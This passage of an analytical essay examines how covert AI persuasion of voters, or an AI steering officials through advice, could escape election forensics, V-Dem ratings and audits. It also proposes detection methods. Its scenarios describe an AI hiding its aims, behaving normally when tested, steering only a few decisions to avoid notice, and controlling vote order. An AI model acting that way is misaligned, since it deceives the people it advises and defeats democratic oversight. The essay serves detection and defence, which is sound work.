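| Turnout | Ballots | A's votes before | A's share before | A's votes after | A's share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 247 | 49.4% | 257 | 51.4% |
| 55% | 550 | 268 | 48.7% | 279 | 50.7% |
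| 60% | 600 | 303 | 50.5% | 315 | 52.5% |
| 65% | 650 | 313 | 48.2% | 326 | 50.2% |
| 70% | 700 | 346 | 49.4% | 360 | 51.4% |
| Total | 3,000 | 1,477 | 49.2% | 1,537 | 51.2% |

The shift changes the winner but not the relationship between turnout and A's share. A line fitted to the five points falls by about 0.01 percentage points for each extra point of turnout, both before and after the shift. Shpilkin's method would therefore miss it, just as it misses uniform fraud.

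The last digits of A's votes change from 7, 8, 3, 3 and 6 to 7, 9, 5, 6 and 0. Five precincts are too few for a digit test, but across thousands of precincts the last digits would stay evenly distributed, as they would if software had moved the votes. Second digits may change a little because the counts are larger, but a more popular candidate would cause the same change. Round percentages would not become more common.

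In practice, the number of voters persuaded would vary by chance. If each of 600 voters in a precinct had a 2 percent chance of switching, about 12 would switch, give or take three or four. That variation is small, because a candidate's count in a precinct of this size already varies by chance by a dozen or so votes.

An official who moved two of every 100 votes from B to A in the count would produce the same table. A hand count would expose the official, because the paper ballots would still show 1,477 votes for A. If an AI had instead persuaded 60 voters to switch to A, a hand count would find 1,537 votes and confirm that A won. The hand count would be the same if A had won over those 60 voters with a good speech.

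### Bringing voters out or keeping them home

Persuasion that affects turnout is easier to see, but also easier to mistake for ballot stuffing. Suppose a precinct has 1,000 registered voters, of whom 300 vote for A and 300 for B, and an AI persuades 100 more of A's supporters to vote. Turnout rises from 60 to 70 percent and A's share rises from 50 to 57 percent. If this happened in only some precincts, the returns would look like ballot stuffing, as they did on a small scale after the campaign in Finland.

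In a country with reliable poll books, officials could tell mobilised voters from stuffed ballots, because stuffed ballots would have no matching signatures. But the signatures would not show what had persuaded people to come. An analyst might see the tail, check the books, find a real voter for every ballot and reasonably conclude that the campaign had mobilised its supporters.

Discouraging B's supporters would instead lower turnout. If 100 of them stayed at home, turnout would fall to 50 percent and A's share would rise to 60 percent. Tests for ballot stuffing would not flag this precinct. Discouraging voters could also hide stuffing elsewhere, because if many low-turnout precincts looked like this one, the baseline ratio in Shpilkin's method would be three votes for A to every two for B.

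### How much AI can change people's views

In experiments, AI already changes people's minds more than the best human persuaders do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did paid research in advance and could win cash prizes. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

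Much of the advantage seems to come from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were poor at noticing false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, however, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An AI would therefore be more likely to sway an election if it started persuading voters close to polling day.

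These participants were also paid and had agreed to a conversation, typically of about 14 minutes, which voters can decline. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into two steps, receiving the message and then accepting it. Tadepalli reports that only 1.7 percent of the voters one campaign targeted in the 2026 midterms replied to its chatbot. Even if a conversation moved everyone who replied by 20 points, the average change among the targeted voters would be about a third of a point.

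An AI that steered a popular chatbot would not have this problem, because people already consult chatbots on many subjects. But it would have to argue without seeming to. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

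| | Change in standard deviations | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

If the three groups were about the same size, the covert effect is small enough to be due to chance, but the true effect could also be about twice as large as the one measured. Either way, it is much smaller than the effect of the open conversation. The experiment covered one policy and one chatbot, and an economic policy may seldom come up when people ask for recipes or help with a spreadsheet. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if an AI influenced people's news and search results as well.

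Views on candidates may be harder to change than views on policy. Smithsonian Magazine describes experiments before real elections in which chatbots moved candidate ratings by about ten points in Canada and Poland but only a little over two in the United States.

A one-point effect could still matter in a very close race. If half the voters used the steered chatbot and it worked as well for a candidate as it did for the economic policy, the candidate's share would rise by half a point and their lead over a single opponent by one point. That would have been slightly too little to change the result in Florida, where the margin was 1.24 points. The two-point shift in the example above is larger than current evidence on covert persuasion supports, though well within what open persuasion achieves in experiments.

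Tadepalli takes the midterms as evidence that AI persuasion hardly works outside experiments. Republicans bought about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is good evidence against a huge effect but much weaker evidence against a small one, because many other things could have caused a four-point polling error. Advertising results also don't show how well AI persuades people in conversation.

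### Romania's annulled election

A dispute over how voters had been persuaded led Romania's Constitutional Court to annul a presidential election. Table.Media's *Council of Europe cautiously criticizes annulment of election in Romania* (2025) describes Călin Georgescu, a nationalist, as the surprise winner of the first round in November 2024. The court ordered a recount and then upheld the result. Two days later, the president released intelligence files that described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu and suggested that a foreign state was behind it. On 6 December, before the second round could finish, the court annulled the whole election.

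The recount and the annulment don't contradict each other, because the recount concerned the ballots and the case for annulment mostly concerned what had happened to voters before they voted. But the files could not show how many people would have voted differently without the campaign. Evidence that thousands of accounts promoted a candidate is not evidence that they changed the result.

Brussels Signal (2025) quotes Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a think tank, as saying that the documents contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference and no credible links between Georgescu and Russia. The European Court of Human Rights refused Georgescu's request to block the annulment, but refusing an injunction does not establish that the evidence was sound.

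The Venice Commission then published an urgent report on when a court may cancel an election. It accepted that courts need this power, because nobody can rule out fraud, but said that cancellation is justified "only under very exceptional circumstances", according to JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections* (2025). Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* adds that the main test is whether the election's integrity has been "irremediably affected", and that annulment should do less harm than accepting a flawed result. The Romanian rights group APADOR-CH read the report as finding that the court had breached several democratic standards. That reading goes further than the report, because the commission did not examine the facts of the Romanian case, according to its press release *Conditions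 and legal standards that could permit a constitutional court to invalidate elections* (2025).

Covert persuasion by an AI would be even harder to prove in court. The TikTok campaign consisted of public posts, but if a chatbot had made the same arguments in millions of private conversations, investigators might have had nothing comparable to show a judge. A losing candidate could also make the accusation after any close election.

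### Evidence outside the returns

Platform records are the most direct evidence, since they can show who posted what and which accounts acted together. Researchers at the University of Zurich placed undisclosed AI accounts in a Reddit debating forum, an experiment they later abandoned. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) used the episode to study how covert AI accounts try to persuade people. OpenAI has also reported on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in its first report reached much of a real audience, but they may not be typical, because a company is likely to catch the clumsier operations first. If a company's own chatbot is doing the persuading, the company that holds the records also has the most to lose from an investigation.

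Records show what people read, and a randomised comparison can show whether it changed their minds. An election authority could randomly assign volunteers to use one of two chatbots for several weeks, then compare how their views changed. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference on an evenly divided yes-or-no question, it would need about 39,000 people in each group. Asking everyone the same question beforehand could reduce that number considerably. The comparison would miss the steering if both chatbots leaned the same way.

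Researchers can look for the effect in ordinary life with panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly. If 40 percent of voters used a steered chatbot and it moved the national vote by two points, the shift among its users would have to be five points. That is easier to detect, especially if it began soon after the company updated the model. But people choose their own chatbots, so users may differ from other voters. They may be younger, for example, and younger voters may have been changing their minds for other reasons. If almost everyone used the same model, researchers would have few non-users to compare them with.

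Auditors can also test the models themselves. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with language models, and compared the models' influence with that of deliberative polling, in which people discuss an issue after receiving balanced information. This gives auditors a standard for harmful influence that doesn't rely on whether people changed their minds, since any informative conversation might change them. But an audit covers only the version of the model that auditors receive. A steered model might respond fairly in the test and differently to voters in one country a week before an election.

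Detecting the steering before polling day would be much more useful than proving it afterwards. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested warnings on 60 British policy issues where AI had been especially persuasive. Telling people the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue. A public warning during the campaign could undo some of the influence while voters still had time to reconsider, without asking a court to throw out ballots cast by real people.

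## What expert ratings would show if officials kept their offices but an AI decided

An AI could control a government without changing any votes if the winners followed its advice. In a country with free elections and honest counts, ministers could ask an AI which bills to propose, civil servants could use it to draft them, and members of parliament could use it to check them. Everyone would believe the AI was a neutral adviser, but it would have secret aims. The election returns would contain no trace of this, so V-Dem's country experts would be more likely to notice it than a forensic analyst.

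### V-Dem's questions about who governs

V-Dem's elected officials index, the obvious measure to check, would not change if an AI made officials' decisions for them. According to *V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring et al., 2025), the index measures only whether the chief executive and the legislature owe their positions to popular elections, and even sham elections without any competition count. Suppose a country has a single chamber that chooses a powerful prime minister. The country scores 1 if voters directly elect every member, and 0.9 if a general appoints a tenth of them. It would still score 1 if voters elected every member but an AI decided how they and the prime minister voted.

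V-Dem recognises that the official leader may not be the real one, so it tells experts to answer questions about the "effective" head of state or government, such as the communist party chairman in some socialist systems. But it fills in most leaders' names in advance and asks experts not to change them. Experts can write to V-Dem if they think a name is wrong, but the questions are still about a person, and a prime minister who trusts an AI too much still signs the laws.

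Another question comes closer. It asks whose approval the head of state must, in practice, customarily seek before making important decisions on domestic policy. The choices include a foreign power, the ruling party, the military, a religious body and "other". Only an expert who already knew about the steering could choose "other" and describe the AI, and the question doesn't cover a minister who just takes the AI's advice. The answers also don't count towards the Electoral Democracy Index or the Liberal Democracy Index, and V-Dem releases the written descriptions only on request.

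The table covers other items that might register the change:

| Area | What V-Dem asks | Likely effect of hidden steering through advice |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Would it investigate the executive for illegal or unethical activity? | None, because taking advice is neither |
| Courts | Does the executive respect the constitution and obey rulings? | None, if the AI's proposals are legal |
| Autonomy | Do other states control foreign policy? | A lower score only if experts knew that a foreign state controlled the AI |
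| Media | Do journalists face censorship, and do the media offer a range of perspectives? | No censorship, but a narrower range if newsrooms rely on the same AI |
| Civil society | Can groups operate freely, and do policymakers consult them? | None, if consultations continue but no longer affect decisions |

The media item is the most promising, but its effect would be small. If the country had perfect scores on the other four components of the Electoral Democracy Index, and a narrower range of views lowered its freedom of expression score from 0.90 to 0.85, the index would fall by only 0.03. V-Dem requires a fall of 0.1 before it lists a country as becoming more autocratic. It also says that substantial changes in an index reflect changes in several indicators, and in this case most indicators would not change.

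Some scores might even improve. V-Dem's deliberative index includes a question on whether politicians give reasoned justifications for their policies, and an AI could help every minister write better justifications.

### Why façades run by people get noticed

People who rule from behind a façade usually have to make others obey, and that is hard to hide. The *Codebook* gives Vichy France as an example of a country whose own officials provided legal cover for foreign control, but no expert could overlook the German army there. Rulers without an occupying army still have to deal with judges, editors and rivals who refuse to cooperate. Democratic Erosion's *DEED ACE Codebook v7* (2025), the manual for a dataset of events that weaken democracy, has categories for purges of elites, media repression and forced exile. All of these have victims, many of whom will talk to journalists or political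 scientists.

Quieter methods leave witnesses too. In the 1990s, Peru's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, secretly bribed legislators, judges and television owners while elections continued, and everyone who took a bribe knew about at least part of the scheme. Montesinos videotaped many of the payments. After a television channel broadcast one of the tapes in September 2000, President Alberto Fujimori's government collapsed within months.

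An AI that steered officials through advice would not need to bribe or threaten anyone, and the officials could truthfully deny that anyone controlled them. If the AI also helped choose whom to promote, officials who doubted its advice could gradually lose influence without a purge, and each decision would come with a plausible assessment of the candidates' merits. Experts rating civil service appointments would see officials following a careful procedure.

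But advice is a weaker form of control than force. A minister can ignore it, and an AI that started making threats would reveal itself. The AI would have the most power over technical questions, where officials can't easily judge its advice, and the least over questions where they already have firm views. The decisions would also remain visible. An expert might wonder why a government kept making choices that helped neither its voters nor its donors, but none of the V-Dem items above covers puzzling decisions.

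### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control of their governments without any hidden plan. On this view, states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because states need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A government that ruins its workforce loses revenue, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did most of this work, governments would have less reason to care what people wanted. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law meant.

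Competition would drive the change, because a country that insisted on slower human decisions could fall behind its rivals. Each step might look sensible, and every AI might do exactly what its users asked, in which case a whistleblower would have no secret to reveal.

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, as evidence that governments become less responsive when they depend less on their citizens. Norway doesn't fit this argument well, since it has large oil revenues and remains a democracy. Raymond D (2025), in a follow-up post also called *Gradual Disempowerment*, lists it among the cases that researchers should study. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a government comes to depend somewhat less on taxpayers. But Kulveit and colleagues are worried about a state that no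 longer needs people to run its ministries and army, as Norway still does.

Another objection, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose influence. Voters who noticed their influence shrinking might interrupt that progress while they still could. Raymond D also mentions the reply that people could end up better off if total wealth grows faster than their share of it shrinks. Their incomes may rise that way, but they would not regain their say in government.

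V-Dem asks experts how the state raises money, and their answers could in principle show that a government is becoming less dependent on its citizens. But the top answer category combines taxes on income, corporate profits, capital and economic transactions. If a government stopped taxing wages and relied on taxing the profits of AI companies instead, experts would still choose the same answer. Splitting this category would be an easy improvement.

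### Proposed measures of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, AI's role in making policy and interpreting law, and how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. They acknowledge that researchers lack an outside standard for judging such measures. Complexity is a particularly doubtful indicator because tax codes were hard to read long before AI, and an AI could write short, clear laws that served its own aims.

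More than a year later, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, still found no widely accepted measures. They propose counting decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. An analyst would track how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and whether their members are people or AI systems. In a five-member council that decides by majority, any three members are decisive, so an AI that held three seats could decide everything without the other two.

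It is harder to apply this to an AI that has no vote but decides which options people consider. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. Suppose three ministers rank three plans as follows:

| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three ministers must choose among options A, B and C, and a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If they vote on A and B first, A wins but then loses to C, so C is the final winner. If they start with B and C, the final winner is A, and if they start with A and C, it is B. An AI that scheduled the votes could therefore choose the winner, even though the ministers voted honestly. Any two ministers could still decide each vote, so an analyst who looked only at the voting would find that people were in full control.

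Figures on how many officials use AI are easier to collect, but they don't distinguish useful help from loss of control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, raises this objection and suggests testing whether people who oversee AI merely rubber-stamp its decisions. The tester would send them examples they should reject. Approval rates on ordinary recommendations would not be enough, because if 10 of an AI's 1,000 recommendations are flawed, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent and one who approves everything unread approves 100 percent. With 100 deliberately flawed examples, the perfect reviewer would approve none and the careless one all of them. Governments could run this test today, but it would catch inattention, not steering that also looked like good advice to the tester.

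*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed real conversations with AI assistants and found that some users treated the AI as an authority, and some appeared to follow its scripts for personal decisions word for word. Conversations that could disempower users became more common over time in the feedback data, for unknown reasons. Similar research on officials' conversations would be more relevant here, but governments would have to share confidential records.

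Researchers mostly have models of institutions that rely on assumed numbers. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8 percent of their capacity a year. At that rate, half would be gone in about eight years. At 3 percent, the low end of the paper's range, this would take about 23 years. One study it cites in support found that people who relied on AI lost 10 to 15 percent of a skill each month, or more than 70 percent a year if the loss continued. The evidence is too scattered to forecast when a government would pass the point of no return. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but only as shorthand, and does not specify how influence is distributed among people.

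### Whether policy follows public opinion

A more direct test is whether governments do what the public wants. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page compared the answers to 1,779 survey questions on proposed policies with what the American government then did. Once they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no effect on policy.

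Critics replied that the data could not support such a strong conclusion. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time, only slightly more often than the middle class.

Both sides would accept that people can get what they want without having any influence. If a government obeyed only the rich, the middle class would still get its way on most proposals, because it mostly agrees with the rich. The same could happen with an AI. If it decided 100 policies and the public happened to agree with 60 of its choices, policy would match opinion 60 percent of the time. If the AI also persuaded the public to accept 25 of the other 40, the match would rise to 85 percent. A government that tried to follow public opinion, but faced courts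 and budget limits, might manage only 70 percent, and so look less democratic by this measure than the one steered by the AI.

Checking whether opinion or policy changed first would not help, because the AI could change opinion before it changed the policy. The analyst would then see the public ask for something and the government provide it. The analyst could compare policy with opinions from before the AI came into wide use, but a gap between them would not prove steering, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

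Covert persuasion as weak as that seen in current experiments could reverse a majority only on questions where the public is almost evenly divided. But an AI that didn't try to change opinion could still avoid detection by steering only a few decisions. If it steered 20 of 1,000, the match between policy and opinion would fall by at most two percentage points, even if those 20 decisions gave it control of the country's power grid and weapons.

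### Signs that could expose the steering

If people had designed the AI to serve their own interests, some of them might talk, as the people Montesinos bribed could have. An AI that had developed its own aims during training might have no accomplices. Its conversations with officials could still leak, but each one might contain only reasonable advice.

Researchers can also examine the AI itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth team did not find it, and could talk to the model but not examine its internal workings or training data. Inspection is therefore possible today, but governments that rent an AI from a company usually have only the fourth team's level of access. The successful teams also knew to look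 for a problem, and a more capable model might hide its aims better.

Comparing models from different companies requires no special access. A ministry could give three models the details of 200 past tenders and ask which bidder to choose. If two of them each picked one firm 20 times and the third picked it 60 times, someone should investigate the third. The difference would not prove that the third model was wrong, and the comparison would miss a bias that all three shared. An AI might also behave normally when it recognised an old tender, so the ministry should include current ones.

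Governments that use the same AI might start to make oddly similar decisions. Suppose that an unusual clause would normally appear in 5 percent of new energy laws, and that six of the ten governments using one AI adopt it. If they acted independently, the chance of at least six doing so would be about 3 in a million. But governments also copy one another and hire the same consultants, so an analyst would need to compare them with similar governments that used other systems. Laws are generally public, but governments would also have to disclose which AI they had used. The comparison would show whether there was a common influence, but it wouldn't show whether that influence was harmful.

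The timing of adoption offers a better comparison. Suppose that half of a country's ministries start using an AI a year before the others. If one supplier's share of contracts rises from 10 to 16 percent among the early adopters and from 10 to 12 percent in the rest, the AI may account for the extra four points. This standard statistical method works if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Using such comparisons to monitor loss of control is still mostly a proposal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests studies over time for military systems, but warns that people might notice subtle changes only after giving up authority. An AI could avoid this test by giving honest advice until every ministry had adopted it.

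A government could prevent that by always deciding some cases without the AI. For example, officials could decide 1,000 randomly chosen permit applications on their own and another 2,000 with the AI's help. If they approved 60 percent of the first group and 66 percent of the second, the gap would be about three standard errors, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. Officials would also keep the skills they needed to take back control. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check those skills. Any ministry could start deciding cases this way now. The method needs many similar decisions, though, so it would be little help in judging advice on whether to go to war.
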